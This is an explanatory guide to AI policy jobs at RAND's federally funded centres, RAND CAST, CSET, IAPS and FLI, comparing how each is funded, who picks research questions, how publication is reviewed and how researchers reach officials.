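# Choosing between sponsor-directed research at RAND and independent AI policy organizations

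## How the employers are funded and where RAND's AI jobs sit

Much of the US research on how governments and companies should develop, use and regulate AI happens at think tanks. Some do sponsored studies, in which a government office brings a question, agrees on a study and pays for it. Others rely on gifts and foundation grants and choose more of their own questions. RAND, a nonprofit with over 1,000 researchers, began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces and still does most of its work for paying clients, mainly governments. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rely mainly on donors.

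Newcomers who choose RAND over the other three could end up doing either government work or independent research, depending on which RAND unit hires them. RAND's main AI policy center does much of its research with donors' money, and RAND's donors include a foundation that has also funded CSET and IAPS.

### What an FFRDC is

RAND does much of its national security work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An outside organization runs each FFRDC under a long-term agreement with a US government agency. That agency, the sponsor, funds the center and is responsible for its overall use.

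The rules are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, and are being rewritten. The codified section, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, was still in place in June 2026. Most agencies, including GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, already use the shorter text in *FAR Overhaul*, adopted through "class deviations", which are formal permissions to depart from the codified wording. According to the law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the council in charge of the regulation proposed a permanent version of Part 35 on September 18, 2026. It took comments until October 19 and gave no date for a final rule. The definition of an FFRDC has much the same meaning in the codified and shorter texts.

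An FFRDC exists to meet a special, long-term research need that neither the government's own resources nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Unlike ordinary contractors, it gets the access it needs to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, and to government employees and facilities. In return, it must work objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

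According to DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the primary sponsor approves all the work that a defense FFRDC does. Analysts there are independent only in the narrow sense that they are free to reach an unwelcome answer, and they have no right to choose the question.

An FFRDC may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and its agreement with the sponsor must bar it from bidding against other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It can work for other agencies or outside bodies if the sponsor allows it, but work for other agencies must be something the private sector cannot otherwise supply. The bidding ban applies to the center, not its parent, so RAND can run four FFRDCs and still compete for government work through its other divisions.

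An agreement lasts at most five years. *FAR Overhaul* requires the sponsor, before renewing an agreement, to check whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the job, whether the center has stayed objective, and whether its management controls costs. The head of the agency must approve the result. If the sponsor withdraws and no other agency steps in, the center has to close. RAND's Air Force center has nonetheless existed since 1946.

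Congress limits hiring at defense centers more tightly by capping the staff time the Pentagon may buy from all its FFRDCs. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that the cap was 6,053 full-time-equivalent technical staff, with 1,148 of those allotted to the five centers that do studies and analysis. RAND runs three of the five. Sponsors request far more staff time than the cap allows, so strong demand for AI studies does not automatically create new FFRDC jobs.

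### RAND's four centers and its revenue

RAND operates three federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, and one for the Department of Homeland Security.

| Center | Sponsor | Some of its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) | Office of the Secretary of War | Defense strategy, applied science and technology, intelligence methods, personnel |
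| Project AIR FORCE | Under Secretary of the Air Force | Aerospace power, threats and strategy, technology and resource management |
| Arroyo Center | Army Staff (Director, Program Analysis and Evaluation) | Doctrine, force design, training, management of technology |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC) | Department of Homeland Security | Preparedness, acquisition, technology acceleration, regulation |

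None of the four has AI as its sole subject. AI studies turn up in them as part of other defense and security problems.

RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue for fiscal year 2025 at $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and research that RAND initiated itself.

| Source of revenue, FY2025 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17.5% |
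| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15.5% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 12.6% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12.4% |
| Department of the Air Force | 55.7 | 11.9% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10.0% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 6.9% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 3.9% |
| State and local government | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Non-US governments and international NGOs | 11.8 | 2.5% |
| Other nonprofits | 8.3 | 1.8% |
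| Universities | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| Other | 3.5 | 0.7% |
| Private sector | 2.9 | 0.6% |

The four defense, national security and homeland security lines add up to $243.2 million, or 52% of the total. Contributions and foundations account for $91.4 million, or 19%.

The breakdown sorts money by who paid, not by which part of RAND did the work, so the $243.2 million is not a measure of FFRDC income. RAND's National Security Research Division (NSRD), for instance, includes NDRI, but RAND's *About NSRD* says the division also works outside that FFRDC for the State Department, intelligence agencies beyond the Pentagon, allied defense organizations and foundations. Some of that money probably falls in the national security line. An FFRDC can also work for agencies that are not its sponsor, and their payments may fall in other lines. The 52% is therefore a fair measure of how much RAND depends on the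 security agencies, but only a rough guide to the size of the four centers.

### RAND CAST

RAND's best-known AI policy jobs are at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), which is not an FFRDC. It is part of the Global and Emerging Risks division and was formed by merging that division's first two centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center. The subjects RAND lists for the center reflect this merger. They include AI security, computing power, AI's energy needs, and technology policy and governance, as well as resistance to biological catastrophe, the overlap between AI and biotechnology, and "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Another team is building AI systems to carry out the center's own research.

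RAND describes much of CAST's research as independently initiated and supported by donors, though it gives no percentage. This funding puts many CAST jobs closer to those at CSET or IAPS than to a job at Project AIR FORCE. RAND's published donor list covers the whole organization and doesn't show which gifts go to which centers. For FY2025, RAND names two prominent funders of AI safety work among its donors of unrestricted gifts: Longview, a philanthropic adviser and grantmaker, and a fund acting on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, the foundation known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It lists a third, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, among donors who gave for stated purposes. It is reasonable to suspect that some of this money reaches CAST, although the list does not prove it.

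Donors with that interest are giving more. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026, and Longview's at $60 million, rising to an expected $350 million. Those sums make donor-funded posts easier to create, but they also concentrate the field's funding among a few donors.

### Reading a RAND job advertisement

The unit named in a RAND job advertisement is the best clue to how the work is funded. "RAND CAST", "Global and Emerging Risks", or in older postings "TASP" or "Meselson Center", points to a good deal of donor-funded work. So does the name of a CAST manager. RAND's *Staff* lists Bill Zito as head of AI policy, Erich Devendorf as head of AI security and Steph Guerra as head of the AI and biotechnology team. "Arroyo Center" or "Army Research Division", "Project AIR FORCE" and "HSOAC" point to sponsored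 studies. So do "National Security Research Division" (NSRD) and "NDRI", though NSRD also has clients outside its FFRDC. Within NSRD, the Acquisition and Technology Policy program is probably the most likely to want AI specialists.

An applicant can learn much less from the subject of the job. Military uses of AI suggest a defense client, but AI security work could have either defense or non-defense funding. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was among the clients whose RAND projects came to at least $100,000 in FY2025.

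Some job advertisements may describe only a general research post. NSRD builds project teams from across RAND, and CAST also draws on researchers from elsewhere in RAND, so someone in such a post may work for both in the same year. The applicant would need to ask which division expects to pay for most of their time in the first year, and where that money comes from.

### CSET, IAPS and FLI

CSET is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It opened in 2019 with a single large grant from Open Philanthropy, whose *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years. Two years later, CSET announced that a further agreement with the same funder had brought its total funding above $100 million. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. The next tier includes Google.org,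 the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, and there are smaller gifts from Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the National Science Foundation. In its annual report for 2025, however, CSET (2026) thanked Craig Falls and Google.org for the largest gifts of the year, at $1 million or more each, and did not list Open Philanthropy. The staff also appears to have shrunk. CSET counted 63 full-time staff in 2023, while its *Our Team* page in July 2026 showed 49 people who were neither non-resident fellows nor affiliates. These changes are a reason to ask about the budget rather than evidence of trouble, because the two staff counts may not use the same basis and money from older grants can outlast the year of the gift. CSET does not lobby or advocate for policies, though its publications may assess which actions would serve security. Individual staff do take policy positions under their own names.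 In 2025, for example, three CSET analysts argued in *The Hill* against a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

IAPS is not a separate legal entity. IAPS's *Governance* explains that it is fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a California-based charity and think tank that provides its legal home and runs its operations. This kind of sponsorship is unrelated to the sponsorship of FFRDCs. IAPS answers to the charity's board, and its staff get their benefits through the charity, as Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025) sets out. Open Philanthropy has been an important funder of IAPS too. Its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support* records a grant of $2.9 million, and its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* (2024) records another of $828,000. Both grants went to salaries and operating costs, so they count as core funding, which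 supports an organization as a whole, rather than project funding, which pays for one specified piece of work.

IAPS takes no money from for-profit organizations, a stricter rule than CSET's. Whether it takes government money is less clear. IAPS has said on its governance page that its funding comes solely from nonprofit philanthropies and individuals, but Longterm Wiki, in an automated check of IAPS's own page in March 2026, found allied governments among the funders. Most likely, IAPS changed its policy and updated the page, and applicants who care about the difference can ask. The two grants suggest that IAPS is much smaller than CSET was at its founding. In an undated recruiting email, *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is hiring!*, Eda described fast growth and openings from junior researcher to research director, on teams covering international strategy, computing policy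 and frontier security. The work mixes long research projects with quick briefings for decision-makers, and some of it is nonpublic. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gives its purpose as reducing the risks of advanced AI, partly through concrete recommendations and partly by bringing new people into the field.

FLI, a US nonprofit started in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others, leans furthest toward advocacy. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in tokens worth several hundred million dollars at the time. A reserve that large makes an organization less dependent on renewing any one grant. FLI publishes policy research and makes grants to other groups, but it is best known for campaigns. In March 2023 its open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of their most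 powerful systems for six months, and in October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It also lobbies legislators in Washington and Brussels. Researchers there usually start from a position FLI already holds.

### Three kinds of think tank

Scholars of American think tanks generally sort them into three kinds. "Universities without students" let individual researchers or teams choose what to study and raise money for it, mostly from foundations and companies. "Contract researchers" answer specific questions for government clients. "Advocacy tanks" use research to advance an agenda they already have.

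RAND's four FFRDCs are contract researchers almost by definition. FLI is an advocacy tank, if it is a think tank at all, since much of its work is closer to campaigning and grantmaking. CSET is closest to a "university without students", although it is part of Georgetown and had 37 of the university's students as interns in 2023. It also takes part of its agenda from policymakers' questions, as a contract researcher would, but doesn't charge them.

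IAPS and RAND CAST are hard to classify. IAPS has research agendas and does not campaign the way FLI does, but it exists to reduce a particular risk, so its work has a direction before any study begins. CAST resembles a university without students, but it is part of RAND, the country's most famous contract researcher, and is subject to RAND's rule against advocating for specific policies.

The typology fits poorly because it treats three separate facts as one: who pays, who picks the questions, and whether the organization argues for an outcome. At CAST, a donor may pay, RAND's researchers may pick the question, and nobody is supposed to campaign on the answer. The labels also describe whole institutions, but a large one like RAND contains units that would each get a different label, so classifying the unit is more useful to someone with a job offer.

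## Who chooses the research questions

Government officials decide which studies RAND's federally funded centers carry out, though RAND researchers suggest some topics and help word the questions. At donor-funded organizations, the leaders usually decide, within a field the donors already cared about. Junior researchers have limited say in either place, because even an organization that is free to set its own agenda can give its newest employees fixed assignments.

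### From an official's request to a finished study

The U.S. Army's *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018) sets unusually detailed public rules for the Arroyo Center, RAND's federally funded research and development center for the Army. A committee of generals and senior civilians approves the center's research program each year. RAND's *About Arroyo* names the Under Secretary of the Army and the Vice Chief of Staff as co-chairs and lists 27 seats, including those of the Army's personnel, intelligence and cyber chiefs.

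Every Arroyo study needs a sponsor who is a general or a civilian of similar rank. For example, a general in charge of recruiting could sponsor a study of whether machine learning can predict which recruits will leave early. The general could propose a "core" study, which competes with other proposals for money the Army sets aside for Arroyo each year, or pay for an "add-on" study from their own budget. An add-on study can start at any time of year, provided the Army office that oversees Arroyo approves it and the center is still under its annual limit on staff time.

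The core route is slow. According to the U.S. Army's *RAND Arroyo Center* (2014), the call for requests went out on May 15, requests were due on July 1, and the committee met in August to choose studies for the fiscal year starting in October. There were generally more proposals than money, and the Army judged them on how critical they were, what it could afford, and whether they suited Arroyo's mission and expertise. Those dates are old, but RAND's *Work with Us* describes a similar current calendar for the Air Force, which collects topics in January, approves a plan in June and starts projects on October 1.

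Before the committee votes, the general's staff and Arroyo's managers have to agree on a summary of the work's methods, expected benefits, staff time and milestones. Arroyo also reviews its plans with the Army's studies office to avoid repeating other research. If the committee approves, the general and Arroyo's director have 90 days to sign a final project description.

The project then gets a director from RAND and an "action officer" from the general's staff, who is the team's main contact. The general's office helps the team get access to data and people, and reviews the work at the start, in the middle and at the end. The team must coordinate any change of scope with that office. At the end, the team delivers what the project description promised, usually a report and a briefing. The general must evaluate the project within 90 days and, according to RAND, is responsible for using the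 findings and carrying out the recommendations.

HigherGov's contract record *FA701422D0001 FA701426F0029* shows a nine-month Project AIR FORCE study of space-based interceptors, ordered in January 2026 and worth up to $950,000. HigherGov's *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0052* estimates an average of six full-time staff for another Air Force study, on uncrewed combat aircraft. A new analyst on a project like these would be one of several people answering a question that others had chosen months earlier.

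### Where researchers can shape a sponsored study

Researchers at RAND's Arroyo Center have the best opportunity to propose their own questions before a study has a sponsor. The U.S. Army encourages Arroyo's managers to recommend studies and lets the center spend up to 25% of its annual budget on exploratory and supporting analysis. If no general has taken up an idea, the Army office that oversees Arroyo can sponsor it. A researcher with a question about AI could therefore persuade a manager to fund a small exploratory study, then use the results to find a general to sponsor the remaining work. But the 25% is a maximum that also covers supporting analysis, so much less may be available for researchers' own ideas.

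Negotiating the scope matters almost as much. An official may ask whether the Army should use AI in recruiting, which is too broad to answer in nine months. The team might propose testing whether a model predicts early departures better than current screening does, and for which recruits it fails. The narrower question can produce a finding the official didn't expect, but it leaves out other questions, such as whether the Army should score recruits this way. Project leaders and managers do most of this negotiating.

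Early-career researchers have more control over which projects they join. In its guide to research careers, RAND tells applicants that researchers choose projects that fit their expertise and interests, and can propose new ones and find funding for them. According to the guide, people enter at the associate level on project teams and begin leading teams at the next level up. A new associate's choice depends on which team leaders have work and want their help. Even so, a large institution offers more projects to choose from than a small think tank with a single AI team.

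RAND also has money for questions that no client has asked. It says it relies on philanthropy for subjects that may be too big, complex or new for its clients. CAST involves researchers from across RAND, so a researcher who mostly works on Army projects might be able to take an AI question there if they can't find a sponsor for it.

### Two RAND studies of AI

Two reports show how the source of funding can affect the research question. The first is *Army Analytic Capabilities* (2021), by William Marcellino and colleagues, from RAND's Arroyo Center. According to RAND, the Army's contracting command had awarded almost 170,000 contracts worth $56.4 billion in a single year, but its data scientists could not analyze them properly because the records were in separate databases and they lacked modern tools. The RAND team moved some of the data to a cloud system, ran a small machine-learning analysis,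 and found possible savings.

The second is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, from one of the two centers that later became CAST. RAND paid for it with gifts from its supporters. The report deals with theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who had them could run the model without building it. The researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

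The client for the Army study had a practical problem, private data and the authority to act on the answer. A donor-funded team would have had trouble getting that data. The study of model weights was addressed largely to AI companies, and RAND could begin it without finding a government office willing to take responsibility for the problem.

Army funding did not stop the team from reporting that the Army's own policies kept its data scientists from using common tools. Preventing the theft of powerful AI systems was already a priority for several of RAND's donors, so the second report doesn't show that donor-funded researchers can study whatever they like.

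### Choosing topics at CAST, CSET, IAPS and FLI

At CAST, a researcher needs the support of the center's leaders but not of a government sponsor. The leaders have already chosen the broad subjects, such as AI security and computing power. Some work is tied to particular projects, such as Canary, which RAND runs with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Someone hired for Canary would have less freedom to choose questions than someone hired to work on AI governance in general.

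CSET has traditionally had a more centralized agenda than most think tanks. It hired people for particular lines of research, and the center's leadership, rather than the heads of separate programs, approved their proposals. An applicant should ask whether that is still the practice, because CSET had an interim executive director, Helen Toner, when it published its 2025 annual report. CSET's priorities in that report include the responsible use of AI in national security, a project that uses data to study scientific progress, and more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. A proposal on one of those subjects probably has a better chance of approval than an equally good one on something else.

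Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a two-year grant of $11,510,081 to IAPS for general support, recommended by Open Philanthropy. General support leaves IAPS's leaders free to choose individual studies, but IAPS hires people into teams with set subjects, so a junior researcher on the computing team would probably have to choose a question about computing.

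FLI's large reserve makes it the least dependent on any single new donor, but its researchers may have the least freedom over their conclusions. An employee could study how governments would verify a ban on superintelligence, but would find it much harder to spend a year arguing against the ban.

A new hire at any of these places is likely to begin by helping with someone else's project, so the manager's habits may matter more than the organization's funding. Some senior researchers put junior colleagues' names on reports and let them develop a question of their own, while others mostly want help with drafts.

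### Does donor-funded mean independent?

RAND calls much of CAST's research "independently initiated". The description is fair with respect to government clients, but it is harder to judge whether the work is independent of donors.

Coefficient Giving, mostly under its old name, Open Philanthropy, gave RAND at least $34.5 million in five gifts from 2023 to 2025. The first, in April 2023, was $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, some of it for RAND's graduate school and a new center on China. The training program and research fund got $2.5 million more in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*.

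The other two gifts were closer to CAST's work. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $6 million for TASP, which RAND merged into CAST in October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists $10 million from September 2025. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* also lists about $1 million in general support that Jaan Tallinn gave TASP in 2025.

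The terms of the first four gifts suggest that Open Philanthropy did not closely control the research, since they let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security, including at CSET, where he was the founding director and Open Philanthropy was the main funder. It classed the gifts as work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had little need to choose the research questions because it had already chosen the field and a leader whose judgment it liked.

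Research on nuclear policy suggests that this kind of influence is common. In *Think Tank Funding in America*, a 2025 Quincy Institute panel discussion, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas described a study he did with Kjølv Egeland of 45 leading think tanks in that field. They traced the think tanks' funding and interviewed funders and analysts. All 45 took some money from a source with a stake in nuclear policy, such as a defense company or a government. Direct censorship was very rare, but self-censorship was widespread. Pelopidas also described "perspective filtering", in which think tanks hire people who already agree with their funders. The money then affects what gets written even if those analysts are entirely sincere.

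The comparison with AI is imperfect because a missile maker profits from a favorable report, while a foundation worried about AI usually does not. Pelopidas is also not a neutral observer, since his research program refuses money from both weapons makers and disarmament advocates. But filtering doesn't require a profit motive. A foundation that believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will tend to support people who take the idea seriously, and those people will tend to hire others who do.

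Donors also influence one another. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the program staff of the Bradley Foundation, told the same Quincy Institute panel that when he read applicants' lists of other funders, a familiar foundation reassured him and an odd name led him to ask more questions. If AI funders do the same, a grant from Coefficient Giving may help an organization raise money elsewhere, and a refusal may make that harder.

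Companies are a smaller source of funding. CSET lists among its donors the data company Scale AI, the defense contractor Leidos, and Nvidia, whose chips its analysts study. Nvidia gave under $15,000, which is unlikely to sway a center that has raised over $100 million. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, gave between $200,000 and $499,999.

Government sponsors also filter research questions. The Army officials who choose Arroyo's studies run many of the programs under study, and they have little reason to spend scarce money on a question that only outsiders care about. Their influence is easier to see than a donor's, because the sponsor signs a description of the project, whereas a donor's influence can keep a project from being proposed at all.

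### The disputes of 2023 and 2026

RAND's AI donors became a political issue in late 2023. *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, which fit Open Philanthropy's concerns. Critics saw a wealthy donor with unusual views buying influence over federal policy. RAND defended its advice to the administration as a normal part of its work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

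The gifts and the order were close in time, which is only weak evidence that the donor dictated anything. Matheny had worked on these subjects for years, at CSET and in the White House, and would probably have given similar advice without the money. The money plausibly gave RAND more people to work on the problem. Open Philanthropy had said publicly that it wanted to help produce information policymakers needed, so it would presumably count this as success. A critic could accept all of this and still object that one foundation had such a large part in deciding which risks got expert attention.

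By 2026 the government itself was attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of its followers worry about AI, and Coefficient Giving has long been its largest funder. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, called its ideology "dangerous". According to Forlini, opponents of AI regulation use such attacks to discredit wider public concern about AI.

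None of those remarks mentioned RAND, but they put it in an awkward position between its defense sponsors and its AI donors. RAND lists Michael's office among its clients for FY2025. RAND generally answers doubts about its funding by saying that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. This policy does not settle whether managers will become more careful about AI topics that might annoy a sponsor. The nuclear study suggests that self-censorship is a more likely danger than an order to drop a project.

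Another critic, Williams (2026), argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. A researcher paid by these donors may therefore face suspicion from people who want less regulation and from people who want much more.

### Core and project funding

How donors give may affect a think tank's autonomy more than who the donors are. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, which studies and advises the sector, told the Quincy Institute panel that its global survey of think tanks found this. Short-term project money leaves an organization little time to develop its own ideas, even when it comes from several funders. Core funding makes long-term, self-directed research easier, though it may also make an organization slower to adapt. Only 18% of responding organizations had core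 funding, and 20% got at least four fifths of their money from a single donor.

The survey had 297 usable responses from 95 countries. On Think Tanks emailed it to about 2,400 people, plus contacts of its local partners, so at most about one in eight of those invited took part. The think tanks described their own independence, and those with core funding may be freer for other reasons, such as being richer or better known. The results also cover all kinds of policy research in very different countries. They support a plausible explanation of how project funding limits choice, but an applicant cannot use them to estimate how much freer a US AI think tank becomes when it gets a core grant.

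The word "core" can mislead in a RAND interview. A standing Army budget funds Arroyo's core studies, but the Army committee approves each one, so most of that money works like project funding. IAPS's two-year, $11.5 million grant is core funding in the survey's sense. But Terán Valdez also warned that heavy reliance on one source can pull research toward the donor's priorities, and a grant that large gives IAPS a strong reason to stay on good terms with that funder.

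## Publication, access to officials and influence

Researchers with a government sponsor write for officials who requested the work, but the sponsor has a say in when the public can read it. Donor-funded researchers can usually publish once their own managers approve, but they have to find officials willing to listen. Both groups can spend years meeting officials without changing a policy.

### From finished study to public report

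RAND checks a study before the sponsor reviews it for release. Under its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, RAND reviews a project at the start, during the work and before its products come out. The standards require, among other things, that the methods suit the question and that the recommendations follow from the findings.

RAND's Arroyo Center sends the finished report to the sponsor with a request to publish. The U.S. Army gives the sponsor 30 calendar days to check the facts and whether any of the report must be classified. The sponsor's action officer passes it to other Army offices that may need to check it for classified information, and the Army's public affairs office also has to clear it.

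The sponsor must approve public release unless the report contains factual errors that RAND has not corrected, or classified, proprietary or sensitive information not authorized for release. Army rules forbid sponsors from blocking a report for criticizing the Army or disagreeing with its leaders. A sponsor can therefore ask for corrections but has no right to rewrite findings. Arroyo's analysts may also write journal articles based on their Army work, after a similar security review and with a notice that the article does not represent the Army's views.

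These rules leave plenty of room for delay. They set no penalty for a sponsor who misses the 30-day deadline, and the term "sensitive" is vague. An official who dislikes a result can also attack its method and call it an error.

RAND's other defense centers may work under different terms. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) requires each center's agreement with its sponsor to describe how prepublication review works. The 2019 text of that instruction sets no deadline for the review and lists no permitted grounds for refusing publication. It may be out of date, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon planned to issue a revision in fiscal year 2025. Neither the Army's nor the Pentagon's rules cover HSOAC, the Homeland Security center.

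All three defense centers must send their results to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research archive, except Top Secret documents and a few other types of highly classified documents. The archive also holds restricted documents, so a report in it may not be public.

### Reports that sponsors held back

In the summer of 2005, after 18 months of work, RAND gave the Army secret and unclassified versions of a study called "Rebuilding Iraq." The researchers hoped the unclassified version would inform public debate. But it criticized the White House and the Defense Department, and the Army kept it from the public for more than two years for fear of angering them, according to Mother Jones (2008), which was summarizing an investigation by *The New York Times*. RAND published an Arroyo report on the same planning failures, *After Saddam*, later in 2008. The Army substantially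 revised its rules for Arroyo in 2012, so the episode doesn't prove that sponsors ignore the current rules.

A second dispute, in 2018, concerned a report that used 2014 survey data to estimate the risk of sexual assault at each military base. Pentagon officials said they were worried about the method, while advocates for victims said officials disliked the conclusions, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Withholding Report Ranking Bases’ Sex-Assault Risks*. WFTV, a Florida television station, reported that the Pentagon was still negotiating with RAND and that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had asked for the report's immediate release. RAND published it that September. Estimating risk separately for many bases is statistically hard, so the officials' objection may have been sincere, but it also delayed publication by several months.

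Sponsors do allow RAND to publish harsh reports. The Intercept (2024) described a public, Pentagon-backed RAND study that found US intelligence agencies tend to slant their work to suit the White House. The study cited an inquiry at Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, in which over 65% of respondents believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. The Pentagon was not the study's main target, which may have made it easier to release.

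### Work that only officials can read

RAND runs a website for Project AIR FORCE that is open only to Department of the Air Force personnel, who register with a Defense Department email address and sign in with a government identity card. It holds draft reports, informal papers, briefing materials from unfinished projects, and project information that the government has not cleared for release. An Air Force planner could use a finding well before the public version appears, or one that is never published.

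The center also publishes many reports. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE Publications* lists dozens, including studies of AI for tracking objects in space and of the AI workforce. The list doesn't show how much other work stays internal. RAND says most of its research is unclassified and free on its website, but that describes the whole organization, and even an unclassified draft can be off limits to the public. Analysts at the federally funded centers may never be able to show a later employer some of their best work.

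### Publishing without a government sponsor

A donor-funded paper at CAST goes through RAND's quality review but doesn't ordinarily need a government sponsor's permission. RAND's *Research Integrity* promises open publication and disclosure of who paid for published research. A CAST study that used restricted government data would still need clearance from the office that supplied it. Researchers who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing to the government before publishing it. This requirement can affect former officials at CSET or IAPS as much as those at RAND.

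Some limits on publication come from the subject. A team studying how thieves could steal an AI model, or how AI could help someone make a pathogen, has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

Managers at CSET, IAPS and FLI decide what their organizations publish, and they can be as cautious as a sponsor. A think tank that wants to keep its access to officials has a reason to soften a paper that would embarrass them. Its director can usually block a report for being too critical, which an Army sponsor is not allowed to do. Researchers at donor-funded organizations therefore face less government review but do not necessarily have a stronger right to publish.

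### Advocacy and lobbying

RAND, Georgetown, Rethink Priorities and FLI are all US charities, so the same tax rules apply to each. A charity may not support or oppose candidates for office. It may lobby, which for tax purposes means trying to influence legislation, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. Many charities can instead choose a fixed spending limit. This limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year, plus a percentage of further spending that falls in steps to 5%, up to a maximum of $1 million. Any lobbying by IAPS would count toward Rethink Priorities' limit.

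These rules restrict policy researchers less than newcomers might expect. A study can support or oppose a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view, and doesn't urge them to contact legislators. Testifying at a congressional committee's written request and asking an agency to change a regulation don't count either. A CSET analyst could urge the Commerce Department to tighten its rules on chip exports without using any of Georgetown's lobbying allowance.

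RAND limits its advocacy more than tax law requires. It says it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes, because leaders need to be able to trust its work. Its reports do contain recommendations, so the distinction is between recommending a policy and campaigning for it. A RAND researcher could conclude that governments should require security tests for powerful AI models, publish the evidence and explain it to Congress. FLI could reach the same conclusion, back a particular bill, run advertisements for it and ask the public to call their senators. Its calls for a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence were campaigns of this kind.

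RAND's researchers can write op-eds and testify, and their testimony usually carries a notice that the opinions are their own. Researchers on sponsored studies cannot use findings the government has not yet cleared. CSET's staff can support or oppose a bill under their own names. FLI's staff have the most freedom to campaign, if they agree with FLI's position.

### How researchers reach officials

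Researchers have access when officials read their work, meet them or ask for advice, but they have influence only if this leads officials to do something they would not otherwise have done. Job advertisements and annual reports tend to present evidence of access as if it were evidence of influence.

Sponsored studies offer the most dependable access to officials, because the official who requested the study is also responsible for using its findings. The U.S. Army also sends majors and lieutenant colonels to work at Arroyo for a year, and they then normally spend three years on a senior Army or joint staff. A RAND analyst who works with one of these officers on a project may later know someone in the office that makes the decision.

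Government data can also improve the advice. GAO examined a Pentagon pilot program that gave federally funded centers a simpler way to get sensitive data. Centers with completed projects in GAO's sample said the data had let them give the Pentagon more robust analyses or insights. They were assessing their own work, but the claim is plausible, since a model of military spending should be more accurate when it uses real contracts instead of guesses. Using sensitive data can also make the resulting report harder to publish.

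CAST's access depends more on reputation and personal contacts. In a 2025 advertisement for one-year AI policy posts at TASP, since merged into CAST, RAND described both quick-response work for decision-makers and longer studies. It said that officials at the White House, federal agencies, and the EU and UK governments regularly used the center's research. The center's former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the Pentagon, Congress and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI. These moves give CAST contacts in government, but they are not evidence that officials take its advice.

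CSET and IAPS rely on similar contacts, along with private briefings and testimony. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that most think tanks have no formal power but can sway Congress or the White House if officials trust them. A crisis can suddenly make officials want advice on a subject they had ignored, as COVID-19 did with biological threats, and by then it is late to start learning the subject or meeting people. Public argument can help create this demand for advice. FLI is better placed to do that than RAND because it can seek headlines without worrying about looking partisan to a client.

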